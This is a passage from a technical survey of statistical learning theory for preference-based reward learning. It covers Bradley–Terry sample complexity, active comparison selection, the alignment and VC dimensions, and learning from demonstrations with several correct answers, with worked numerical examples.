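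*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) gives much sharper estimates of how many comparisons it takes to find the direction of w to within a distance ε when feature differences follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In this setting, a direction error of 0.1 means misordering about 3 percent of pairs. The number of comparisons depends on B, the length of w, because a longer w means larger reward differences and fewer mistaken labels. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

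| Length of the weights | Comparisons needed | Example with m = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| B below about 1 | m/(B²ε²) | 40,000 at B = 0.5 |
| B between 1 and 1/ε | m/(Bε²) | 2,000 at B = 5 |
| B above 1/ε | m/ε | 1,000 |

With very little noise, the requirement has the same form as the noise-free bound.

### Recovering the weights

The weights determine the reward of every response, including responses unlike any in the data. Recovering them is harder than predicting the order of familiar pairs, and Ge and colleagues prove that it can be impossible without noise. Suppose that in every pair one summary is both more accurate and briefer than the other. Since no weight is negative, a labeler who makes no mistakes always picks that summary, however much accuracy counts relative to brevity, so the labels rule out no weights. The learner can predict all such comparisons perfectly and still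 cannot tell whether A, which is more accurate, is better than B, which is briefer.

The theorem is stated for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, but the proof covers only values below 1/2. The wider claim is false when there are two features, because a learner that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) never has a squared error above 0.5. The proof still shows that the class is not learnable, since learnability requires success at every ε and δ.

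Bradley–Terry noise makes the same pairs informative. Suppose one summary is ahead by 0.5 on accuracy and 0.1 on brevity. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the reward difference is 0.38 and this summary wins 59 percent of the time. A learner that has estimated this rate can convert it to log-odds of 0.38 and solve 0.5a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.38 to find the accuracy weight, a = 0.7. About 10,000 labels of this single pair would determine that weight to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. With more features, the learner would need pairs that differ in more directions.

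If labelers are twice as consistent as the model assumes, though, the log-odds are 0.76. No permitted weights produce a difference that large, and the best fit puts all the weight on accuracy.

Noise helps only in some settings. In the Gaussian setting of Hsu and Mazumdar, a learner estimating the direction of w does better with less noise. The pairs in that setting include trade-offs of every kind, so correct labels alone are enough to locate the dividing plane. Noise helps when the data lack such trade-offs, or when the learner needs the length of w, which cannot be determined from noise-free labels.

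### How precise are the fitted weights?

Zhu and colleagues prove the standard guarantee for fitting a linear reward by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n compared pairs. If the pairs vary in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The square of the left side is the average of ((ŵ − w)·Δ)² over the data. The bound therefore limits the typical error in the fitted reward differences, on the pairs that labelers saw. For a fixed γ it is of order √(m/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it.

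The distance between ŵ and w is at most 1/√κ times the bound above, where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This eigenvalue measures how much the compared pairs differ in the direction where they differ least. Suppose the summaries in a pair typically differ by 0.5 in brevity but by only 0.05 in accuracy, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues are then 0.25 and 0.0025, so the bound for the accuracy weight is ten times as large as the bound for the brevity weight. Shrinking it to the same size takes 100 times as many comparisons.

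If the summaries never differ in accuracy, κ is zero and the data contain no information about that weight. Zhu and colleagues handle this case by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. The bound then remains valid, but in the direction where the data don't vary, it is barely tighter than the limit they had already assumed on the length of w. A policy that relies on the fitted reward in such a direction can do badly, so they also study a pessimistic version that discounts responses the data cover poorly.

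Good coverage is not enough by itself. Half of the pairs could have a feature difference of (0.5, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.5). The eigenvalues are 0.18 and 0.08, so the pairs cover both directions well, and the guarantee applies with Bradley–Terry noise. But one summary in every pair scores higher on both features, so without noise, nothing about the weights could be learned from the labels.

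The factor γ can matter as much as κ. If D is the largest reward difference that the class allows, then γ is essentially 1/(2 + e⁻ᴰ + eᴰ), the slope of the logistic function at D. This is 0.105 for D = 2 and 0.0066 for D = 5. The required number of comparisons grows like 1/γ², so the second case needs about 250 times as many. When a reward difference is large, nearly all comparisons favor the same option, so they give little information about the size of the difference. In the setting of Ge and colleagues, no reward difference exceeds 1, so γ is at least 0.197 and has little effect on the number of comparisons needed.

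How much of this exponential growth occurs depends on the pairs. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, show that it disappears when feature differences are Gaussian. In that case, once n exceeds a constant times B(m + log(1/δ)), the fitted model's average log loss is within order (m + log(1/δ))/n of the best possible, with no further dependence on B. They also explain that some exponential dependence on B is unavoidable if the only assumption is that large differences are rare.

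With fewer comparisons than that, some plane may separate all the labels correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so unrestricted maximum likelihood has no solution. This always happens when the labels have no noise. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the length of the weights, but when the labels are separable, the developers' choice of cap helps determine the length of ŵ. Chardon and colleagues also cite bounds for a closely related noise model. The bound on the error in the direction of w shrinks like 1/√B, while the bound on the error in its length grows like B^(3/2). Making the true weights four times as long therefore halves the first bound and multiplies the second by eight.

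Ge and colleagues extend the guarantee to other noise models for which F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) stays above some positive number. They require this for every z, and even the logistic function fails that requirement because the expression tends to zero as z grows. But reward differences in their setting always lie between −1 and 1, and both common models satisfy the condition on that range.

All of these results on the weights assume that the true reward is linear. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) bound how much true reward a policy trained by RLHF loses when the true reward isn't linear. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first is of order √(m/n), multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/√κ. The second is twice the largest gap between the true reward and its best linear approximation. If that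 approximation is off by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound never falls below 0.2, however many comparisons the developers collect.

### Choosing the comparisons

The results so far assume a passive learner, which takes whatever pairs arrive, whereas an active learner chooses them. Ge and colleagues argue that active learning is closer to how developers work, since they curate pairs before paying for labels. An active learner can also avoid the case in which one summary is always better on everything.

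Their algorithm for noise-free labels chooses each comparison to narrow the range of possible weights. In the accuracy and brevity example, the accuracy weight a could initially be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner first constructs two summaries, one ahead on accuracy by as much as it is behind on brevity, so they would tie if a were 0.5. The labeler, whose true a is 0.7, prefers the more accurate one, so a must be above 0.5. The next pair trades one point of accuracy for three of brevity and would tie at 0.75. The labeler prefers the briefer summary, so a is below 0.75. A third pair, which would tie at 0.625, narrows the range to between 0.625 and 0.75. After seven questions, the range is less than 0.01 wide.

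With m features, the learner repeats this search along each of m − 1 directions, until the weights still possible fit in a box with sides of 2ε/√(m − 1). The centre of the box is then within ε of the true weights. This takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions, or about 900 for 100 features and ε = 0.01. If the features of the constructed responses are slightly off, each answer still removes at least two-fifths of the remaining range. Making ε ten times smaller adds three or four questions per direction, whereas a passive learner with noise-free Gaussian pairs would need ten times as many comparisons.

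Noise removes most of this advantage. The noisy version of the algorithm asks each question T times and follows the majority. If the vote is too close to call, the learner concludes that the true weights lie near the current dividing plane and moves on to the next direction. Ge and colleagues state that the total number of labels is of order

log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1))

This omits the number of different questions, m log(√m/ε). They also evaluate the formula for logistic noise incorrectly, getting a total of order (√m/ε) log(1/δ). The correct total is of order m²/ε², up to logarithms, because p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√m) and each question therefore needs on the order of m/ε² repetitions. With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the constants in their proof give about 7 million repetitions of each of some 600 questions, or roughly 4 billion labels.

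The number is still polynomial, so their conclusion that an active learner can recover the weights efficiently stands. Their claim that it needs fewer labels than a passive learner does not follow. When the pairs vary well in every direction, the bound of Zhu and colleagues requires on the order of m/ε² comparisons, fewer than the halving algorithm by a factor of about m. The halving algorithm needs more labels because it uses each batch for one cut and then discards it, while logistic regression uses every label to improve all the weights at once.

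An active learner can combine the two approaches by choosing informative pairs and fitting all the labels together. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses whose feature difference Δ is poorly covered by the earlier data, as measured by √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ). In the dataset where summaries differed much more in brevity than in accuracy, a new pair that differs by 0.2 in accuracy alone scores 4, and one that differs by 0.2 in brevity alone scores 0.4.

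### Can a learner write its own questions?

The halving algorithm assumes that the learner can produce a response with any required features, to any required precision. In their theorems, Ge and colleagues count the questions the learner asks but not the work of writing them. A skilled writer might be able to produce such responses for two features that people understand. With thousands of features inside a neural network, the learner would have to invert the network, which means finding text that yields the required feature values, and many combinations of values may not correspond to any text. Ge and colleagues suggest numerical methods for the inversion and cite evidence that programs can generate useful artificial examples for text classification, but they acknowledge that constructing the queries and inverting the features remain challenges for language models.

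Generating many ordinary responses and choosing which to compare is more realistic. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats the last layer of a reward model as a linear reward and selects comparisons by their Fisher information. For the Bradley–Terry model, this is the sum of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ over the chosen pairs, where p is the probability that the first response wins. With many labels, the inverse of this matrix gives the variances and covariances of the errors in the weights. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same principle one step at a time and chooses the labeler along with the conversation.

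The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two responses are equally good, and ΔΔᵀ is large when their features are far apart. The most useful comparison is therefore often between two very different responses of about the same quality, such as a long, accurate summary and a short, careless one. But if all the candidate responses are equally accurate, no rule for selecting pairs can reveal how much accuracy matters.

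## Is there a single test of whether a reward class is learnable?

The bounds for linear rewards grow with the number of features. Other reward classes, such as the functions that a neural network can compute, have no fixed list of features to count. Learning theorists instead look for a number that they can define for every class and that is finite if and only if the class is learnable. They have found such numbers for several learning problems. The right number depends on whether the learner has to judge responses, choose among them or write them.

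### Finite classes

The easiest classes contain only finitely many reward functions. Suppose that labelers make no mistakes and that the true reward is in the class. As in the linear case, a function that misorders many pairs soon disagrees with a label. If the class has |R| functions, the chance that any function with an error above ε agrees with all n labels is at most |R|e^(−εn). This falls below δ once

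n ≥ (ln |R| + ln(1/δ))/ε

The learner can then pick any function that agrees with all the labels. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a class of 1,000 functions requires 231 comparisons and a class of a million requires 369. If labelers make mistakes, the learner can still predict new labels almost as well as the best function in the class. However, the bound then has ε² in place of ε, which makes it about 20 times as large here.

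A neural network also defines a finite class, because a computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, note that N parameters of 32 bits each give at most 2^(32N) functions, so the logarithm of the number of functions is at most proportional to the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the formula gives about 440 million comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a network more than a thousand times larger to fewer than 65,000 comparisons, so counting functions can greatly overstate how many a network needs.

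### Learning from one good answer

Joshi and colleagues use finite classes to study data that contain no comparisons. Each training prompt comes with one good answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a language model on examples written by people or other models. Other answers may be just as good, but the data do not show them. The learner then has to answer new prompts. In the simplest version, a reward function either accepts an answer by giving it reward 1 or rejects it by giving it reward 0.

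Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a small class, whereas earlier work assumed that the demonstrator's policy does. They prove that their assumption is weaker when the demonstrator always answers correctly. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions, and a reward class only has to describe what makes them correct. A policy class has to describe which one a particular person would write. If every answer is good, the learner can answer well without any data, but no amount of data would let it copy the demonstrator's choices on infinitely many prompts.

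In this setting, a learner can find a reward function that fits the data and still answer wrongly. Suppose that every prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and that the class has two functions, one that accepts only A and one that accepts both. If only A is good, every example shows A, which fits both functions. A learner that picks the function that accepts both may then answer B to every new prompt and always be wrong.

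Maximum likelihood can fail as well. Suppose the true function accepts 11 answers and a false one accepts 10. They share only one answer, and the demonstrator always gives it. The learner compares two policies, one for each function, that choose evenly among the accepted answers. The false policy gives the demonstrated answer probability 1/10 and the true policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false policy however many examples there are, and nine in ten of that policy's answers are wrong.

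The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues avoids both problems because it never settles on one function. It starts by giving every function a weight of 1, and then handles each example in three steps:

1. Give the answer for which the functions that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every function that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

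The learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were good. Because it chooses the answer with the most weight, the weight added in step 3 is never more than the weight removed in step 2, so the total never exceeds |R|. The true function always accepts the demonstrated answer, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed |R|. With a million functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes over any number of prompts. Without the doubling, the same method can make nearly half a million mistakes on some classes of that size.

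For prompts drawn at random, the learner goes through the data once and answers each new prompt as it would have done at a randomly chosen point along the way. After n examples, its error rate is at most

(16 ln |R| + 12 ln(2/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million functions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 5,700 examples. The drawback is computation. The algorithm stores a weight for every function, so a direct implementation needs memory and time that grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

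If demonstrators make mistakes, the learner aims to do nearly as well as they do, and the bound on the number of examples grows like 1/ε². Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives a single answer cannot avoid this growth in general. If it may give two or more answers and only the best one counts, the number of examples grows like 1/ε. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the good one 52 percent of the time. To come within 0.01 of the demonstrator with a single answer, a learner needs thousands of examples to work out which answer is slightly more common. A learner that may give two answers can give both, although somebody still has to pick the better one.

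### The VC dimension

When a class is infinite, ln |R| is infinite too, even if the class is easy to learn. For example, one reward function might accept every summary of at most 50 words, another every summary of at most 51, and so on without end. A few labelled summaries would still be enough to estimate the cutoff.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the variety in a class of binary functions without counting them. A class shatters a set of responses if, for every way of marking the responses good or bad, some function in the class produces those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The word-limit class shatters any single summary but no pair, so its VC dimension is 1. No limit accepts the longer of two summaries and rejects the shorter, and two summaries of equal length always get the same mark.

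A class with VC dimension d can mark n responses in at most about (en/d)ᵈ different ways, and this count replaces |R| in the argument for finite classes. If the VC dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large sets of responses that the class can mark in every possible way, so the learner can't infer the remaining marks from the ones it has seen. *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) states the resulting theorem that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. When it is finite, choosing the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data succeeds, apart from some technical exceptions. The number of features m appears in the bounds for linear rewards because halfspaces through the origin in m dimensions have VC dimension m.

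This answer applies to a learner that has to judge whether each response is good. A learner that only has to choose one good response can sometimes succeed even when the VC dimension is infinite.

### The alignment dimension

Hanneke and colleagues found the corresponding number for choosing a good response. They assume that, for almost every prompt, the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least γ. Each training example is a prompt with k responses drawn independently from the reference policy, each labeled as good or not. The learner then picks one of k fresh responses to a new prompt.

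The learner cannot succeed if all k candidates are bad, so k must be large enough to make that unlikely. Hanneke and colleagues reserve half of the permitted error ε for this event and use

k ≥ (1/γ) ln(2/ε)

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this gives 5 × ln 40, or about 18.4, so the learner needs 19 candidates. The probability that all 19 are bad is at most 0.8¹⁹, about 1.4 percent.

Whether the learner can pick a good candidate depends on the alignment dimension of the reward class. The definition uses pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the number of pairs in the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

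The word-limit class has alignment dimension 0, because no function in it accepts the longer of two summaries and rejects the shorter. Adding the opposite rewards, which accept every summary above some length, raises the dimension to 1. One function can then accept only the shorter summary in a pair and another function only the longer, but no single function can favour the shorter summary in one pair and the longer summary in another.

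The alignment dimension is never larger than the VC dimension. If a class shatters d pairs, taking one response from each pair gives d responses that it shatters in the ordinary sense. Now suppose each reward function in the class accepts a response when the response's score w·φ(x, y) reaches some threshold. Every winner has a higher score than the loser in its pair, so shattering d pairs requires halfspaces to shatter d feature differences. The alignment dimension of this class is therefore at most m, the number of features.

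Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of binary rewards is learnable for choosing a good response if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. A class is learnable in this sense if, for every γ, ε and δ, some finite number of candidates and some finite number of training prompts are enough.

### Three instructive classes

Hanneke and colleagues give three examples to show that the theorem adds something, because the VC dimension can give different answers and a simpler learning method can fail.

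Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with a cautious response and a bold one. The cautious response is always good, and the class contains a reward function for every possible way of labeling the bold responses good or bad. The class therefore shatters the set of all bold responses, so its VC dimension is infinite. Its alignment dimension is 0 because no function in the class labels a bold response good and the cautious response to the same prompt bad.

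The learner needs no training data for this class. If a cautious response is among the candidates, it picks that one. Otherwise all the candidates are the same bold response, which is probably good because at least one candidate probably is. A learner that starts by fitting a reward function can do much worse. If the bold response is always bad, a function that gives both responses reward 1 on every new prompt still fits any finite dataset, and the learner may then break the tie by choosing the bold response every time.

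Better fitting does not always solve the problem. Suppose each prompt has 11 responses, numbered 1 to 11. The responses up to some cutoff are good and the rest are bad, and the cutoff varies between prompts without any pattern. The reference policy produces only the last good response and the first bad one, each half the time. A learner that fits a binary reward function in advance does not know the cutoff for a new prompt. Accepting response 5 helps if the cutoff is 5 but does harm if it is 4.

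If the cutoff is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10 and the learner breaks ties at random, even the best binary function leads to a bad choice in 45 percent of the cases where both responses appear. Hanneke and colleagues state that the fitted function is wrong about at least half of the responses, which is slightly too high because a function that accepts response 1 and rejects response 11 does a little better. The error approaches one half as the number of possible responses grows.

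A learner that looks at the candidates before deciding can handle this class by picking the lowest-numbered response, since a lower-numbered response is always at least as good as a higher-numbered one. A real-valued reward that falls as the number rises would also work. Developers' reward models are real-valued, so the example does not show that their usual method fails. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a learned real-valued reward is enough for every class with finite alignment dimension.

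A pessimistic learner also solves the numbered example. It considers every reward function that both fits the training data and accepts at least one candidate, and it accepts a response only if all of these functions do. If the candidates are responses 4 and 5, all of these functions accept response 4, so the learner picks it.

Pessimism fails on the last example. This class is like the class of cautious and bold responses, except that on one unknown prompt the roles are reversed: there the bold response is certainly good and the cautious one may be bad. The class has alignment dimension 1. When both responses to a new prompt are among the candidates, only the cautious response is acceptable under some remaining functions, and only the bold one under others. No response is acceptable under all of them, so pessimism cannot choose one. The learner can still do well by picking the cautious response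 unless the training data have shown it to be bad for that prompt. The exceptional prompt will probably appear in the training data if it is common, and mistakes on it matter little if it is rare.

### From comparisons to a choice

To prove that a finite alignment dimension is enough, Hanneke and colleagues reduce choosing a response to predicting comparisons. For each reward function, they define a comparison function that takes a prompt and two responses. It returns the good response if exactly one is good, and is undefined otherwise. Leaving it undefined lets the learner ignore irrelevant differences. In the class of cautious and bold responses, the comparison function never has to record whether the bold response is good, because the cautious one is good either way.

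A partial class is a set of functions that may be undefined at some points. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) explains that partial classes are a convenient way to express assumptions about the data, but that choosing the function that best fits the training data generally fails for them. The VC dimension of a partial class is the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces every pattern without any undefined values. For comparison functions, this is by definition the alignment dimension. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Noga Alon, Hanneke and two colleagues, 2021) showed that this dimension determines whether a partial class is learnable. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) also uses this result.

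To get training data, the learner picks two of the k responses to each prompt at random. It keeps the pair as a labelled comparison if exactly one response is good, and discards it otherwise. It then learns from these comparisons with a method based on the one-inclusion graph. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) describes the basic version. The learner lists every combination of winners that the class allows for the training pairs and a new pair. Each combination is a point in the graph, and an edge joins two combinations that differ in the winner of only one pair. The learner then gives each edge a direction, without using the labels.

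At most two combinations fit the training labels, and they differ only in the winner of the new pair. If one fits, the learner predicts the new pair's winner in that combination. If two fit, an edge joins them, and the learner predicts the winner in the combination the edge points to.

The class on which pessimism failed shows how this settles ties. C marks a prompt where the cautious response wins, and B marks one where the bold response wins. The bold response wins on at most one prompt, so with three prompts the class allows CCC, BCC, CBC and CCB. Edges join CCC to each of the others, and the learner points all of them towards CCC. After seeing the cautious response win on two prompts, it therefore predicts the same for the third. If the truth is CCB, the learner is wrong only when the new prompt is the one marked B, which happens one time in three.

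In general, if the VC dimension is d, the learner can direct the edges so that at most d lead away from each combination. The learner makes a mistake only when the new pair's edge leads away from the true combination. The new pair is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 pairs, so the probability of a mistake is at most d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and n = 999 comparisons, this probability is at most 1 percent.

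That is an average over training sets, but learnability requires success with probability 1 − δ. To meet this requirement, Hanneke and colleagues combine several predictors, each of which depends on a small part of the data, into a single function that predicts the winner of any pair.

The learner then runs a tournament between all pairs of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. This works if the predictions are right for every pair with one good and one bad response, even if they are wrong for other pairs. Suppose that 4 of the 19 candidates are good. Each good one beats all 15 bad ones, so it has at least 15 wins, while a bad one can beat at most the other 14 bad ones.

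With 19 candidates there are 171 pairs, and they share the half of ε that remains. The comparison function may therefore be wrong on at most 0.025/171 of pairs, or about 1 in 6,800. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this takes a number of training prompts of order

(k²/ε) [d ln²(dk/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

with d replaced by 1 if it is 0. For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and the other values as before, the formula gives about 4.9 million prompts, up to an unspecified constant. The bound grows with the number of candidates because more candidates mean more pairs in which a wrong prediction could spoil the tournament.

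### Why the dimension must be finite

To prove the converse, Hanneke and colleagues take d pairs that the class shatters, where d is large, and flip a coin to choose the good response in each pair. They set up the prompts and the reference policy so that every response is equally likely to appear. Half are good, so γ is 1/2.

A training set of n prompts with k responses each can contain responses from at most nk pairs. If the number of shattered pairs, d, is at least 4nk², then with probability at least 3/4 none of the k new candidates comes from a pair the learner has seen. In that case, whichever candidate it picks is good with probability 1/2, so its average error is at least 3/8. For 1,000 prompts with 19 responses each, about 1.4 million shattered pairs are enough for this bound to hold. If the alignment dimension is infinite, there are enough pairs for any n and k.

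The two halves of the proof determine which classes are learnable, but their bounds on the amount of data needed are far apart. With 19 candidates and ε = 0.05, the upper bound is at least 7,000 prompts per unit of the dimension, while the lower bound is only about one prompt per 1,400 units, and for a less demanding error. Hanneke and colleagues list the best possible dependence on γ, ε and δ as an open problem.

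### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to binary rewards, which suit tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. They suit summaries and conversations less well, because quality there is usually a matter of degree. Hanneke and colleagues say that extending the theory to real-valued rewards and preference labels would be more significant and more difficult, partly because it is unclear what should replace γ as a measure of the reference policy's quality.

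The true reward must also belong to the class, and the labels must contain no mistakes. Binary rewards remove one obstacle that noise created for linear rewards, because a good response always scores 1 more than a bad one, so the two are never nearly tied. But a Bradley–Terry labeler would choose at random between two good responses, and the learner could not tell those labels from informative ones. In the theorem, the learner knows which pairs to discard because each sampled response has its own mark.

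Each training prompt comes with k marked responses. The marks cover only these sampled responses, so nobody has to list every good answer. The proof uses only two of the k responses, so two would be enough. Hanneke and colleagues conjecture that the alignment dimension also determines which classes are learnable when each training prompt has just one marked response.

The assumption about the reference policy is more demanding. The learner has to know some γ that holds for almost every prompt, and the number of candidates grows like 1/γ. If good responses appear only once in a thousand samples, the formula gives about 3,700 candidates, and the learner has no more efficient way to search for them. Bounds for learners that choose their own queries often involve a different quantity, the eluder dimension.

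There is also no efficient algorithm for the general case. With d = 10 and 1,000 comparisons, the graph can contain up to about 10²⁴ combinations of winners. Some classes can be much easier, such as linear scores with a threshold, where the learner can skip the graph and find a plane that separates the winners' feature differences from the losers', as in the noise-free linear case.

### Producing an answer instead of choosing one

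A learner that writes its own answer neither needs a reference policy nor gets help from one. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for infinite reward classes, at first assuming that each prompt has at most ℓ good answers. It compares three kinds of training data: all the good answers to each prompt, a judgment of whether one answer proposed by the learner is good, and one good answer chosen by a demonstrator.

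If the number of possible answers is finite, the same classes are learnable from full sets and from verdicts, and a single dimension determines which classes these are. Demonstrations are weaker. In one example, each prompt has three possible answers. Most functions in the class accept answer 1 on every prompt, together with either 2 or 3, in a pattern that varies between functions. One further function accepts 2 and 3 on every prompt and rejects 1. A single full set shows which kind of function is true, so the learner can then always answer 1 in the first case and always answer 2 in the second. But if the demonstrator never shows answer 1, the learner can't tell whether it is good and so can't safely choose it. Answering 2 or 3 on a new prompt may be no better than a guess.

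Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if a related class is learnable from full sets. They form the related class by taking up to ℓ + 1 reward functions at a time and keeping only the answers that all of them accept. A demonstration that several functions accept cannot distinguish between them, so the learner needs an answer that suits all the functions that remain plausible. Groups of ℓ + 1 are large enough to show when no such answer exists. If a set of functions has no answer in common, any one of them accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers, another function in the set rejects it. The first function and those that reject its answers form a group of at most ℓ + 1 functions with no answer in common.

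Even when a class can be learned from either demonstrations or full sets, demonstrations can require far more examples. The number can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of good answers per prompt, compared with 1/ε for full sets, apart from logarithmic factors. With three good answers per prompt and ε = 0.05, 1/ε^ℓ is 8,000 and 1/ε is 20. This does not contradict the logarithmic bound of Joshi and colleagues, because that bound applies to finite classes and the classes that need this many demonstrations are infinite.

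The theory's guarantees can fail if the true reward lies outside the class. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that answers prompts one after another and sees one good answer each time. In the realizable case, where the true reward is in the class, the paper identifies a dimension that determines how many mistakes the learner makes, extending the work of Joshi and colleagues to infinite classes. Without realizability, the learner's excess mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of prompts, even for a class of only three functions.

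Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues adapt the argument to randomly drawn data. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible answers, and the class contains three reward functions, which accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The good answers are 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time, and only 3 the rest of the time. A demonstrator who chooses evenly among the good answers shows each answer a third of the time. The learner should avoid answer 3, but the demonstrations would look the same if the answer to avoid were 1 or 2. Averaged over these three possibilities, any learner gives a wrong answer 4/9 of the time, however much data it has. The best function in the class misidentifies the good answers only 1/3 of the time, so the gap is 1/9.

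All of these tests for producing an answer rely on a limit ℓ on the number of good answers, and an essay prompt has no obvious limit. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that without one, no dimension of the usual kind can determine learnability, whether the data are full sets or demonstrations. A dimension is of the usual kind if its value for a class is the largest value, or the limit of the values, that it takes on finite parts of the class. The VC dimension and the alignment dimension are both of this kind, since shattering d points or pairs takes only 2ᵈ functions.

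The proof assumes that such a dimension exists and derives a contradiction. It divides the prompts into blocks, with j + 2 possible answers to each prompt in block j. For each block there is a class whose functions reject one answer to every prompt in that block and accept every answer elsewhere. The rejected answer is answer 1 except on finitely many prompts, where it can be any answer. Those exceptions could be anywhere in the block, so no learner can get its error there much below 1/(j + 2). The class is therefore not learnable, so its dimension must be infinite, which implies that some finite part of the class has dimension at least j.

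We can combine one such finite part from every block into a single class. This class is learnable, because random guessing is accurate enough in all the later blocks and the earlier blocks contain only finitely many exceptions to learn. But its dimension is at least j for every j, so the dimension is infinite, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument does not apply when the learner must choose among candidates from the reference policy. A learner that writes its own answer can guess among all j + 2 possibilities and will rarely hit the single bad one. But if the only candidates are the bad answer and one good one, a random choice is wrong half the time, however many other good answers exist.

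Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues leave open whether a family of dimensions, one for each error level ε, could determine learnability when every prompt has finitely many good answers but no single limit on their number holds for all prompts. Such a family already exists for learning real-valued functions, where a version of the VC dimension counts only differences larger than a chosen size.

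## Which richer reward classes have guarantees?

The alignment dimension does not cover the real-valued rewards that developers usually fit to preference data. Researchers have proved guarantees for these rewards one class at a time. Each guarantee requires an assumption about the true reward, such as that it depends on few features or changes smoothly.

### Sparse linear rewards

A linear reward is k-sparse if at most k of its m weights are nonzero. Labelers might care about only a few features, even if developers don't know in advance which ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, work out how much this helps. They measure the average squared error in the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. For dense weights, the best possible error after n comparisons is of order m/n. For sparse weights it is of order

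k log(m/k)/n

The logarithm reflects the extra data needed to find out which features matter. The method that achieves this rate fits a separate reward for every choice of k features and keeps the best one. With 2,048 features and k = 20, that means fitting about 10⁴⁸ rewards.

A practical method fits all the weights at once and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. This ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and developers don't have to know k. Under a condition on the data, the error is of order k log(2m)/n. The table gives the numerators of the three rates for 2,048 features. Dividing each numerator by the target error gives the number of comparisons needed, up to constants.

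| Nonzero weights | Dense rate | Best sparse rate | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,048 | 93 | 166 |
| 100 | 2,048 | 302 | 832 |
| 250 | 2,048 | 526 | 2,079 |

Sparsity greatly improves the guarantee if 1 percent of the features matter, but if 12 percent do, the bound for the ℓ1 penalty is no better than the bound for dense rewards.

The condition on the data requires the pairs to vary enough in every direction dominated by a few features. It fails if two features, such as length and the number of facts, almost always change together, because we then can't tell from the labels which one matters. Without this condition, the guarantee is only of order √(k log(2m)/n). With k = 20 and 10,000 comparisons, that is 0.13 instead of 0.017, not far below the dense rate of 0.20.

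With m features, the condition also forces the root-mean-square length of feature differences to be at least √(m/2), or 32 for 2,048 features. The constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the product of this length and the maximum allowed length of the weights. Yao and colleagues treat both lengths as fixed, but as m grows, the stated rate holds only if the maximum allowed length of the weights shrinks.

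Whether a reward is sparse depends on which features developers use to describe the responses. If the features are accuracy and brevity, a reward that depends only on accuracy has one nonzero weight. The same reward has two if the features are accuracy plus brevity and accuracy minus brevity, although both sets of features allow exactly the same linear rewards. The individual outputs of a network's last layer need not match anything people care about.

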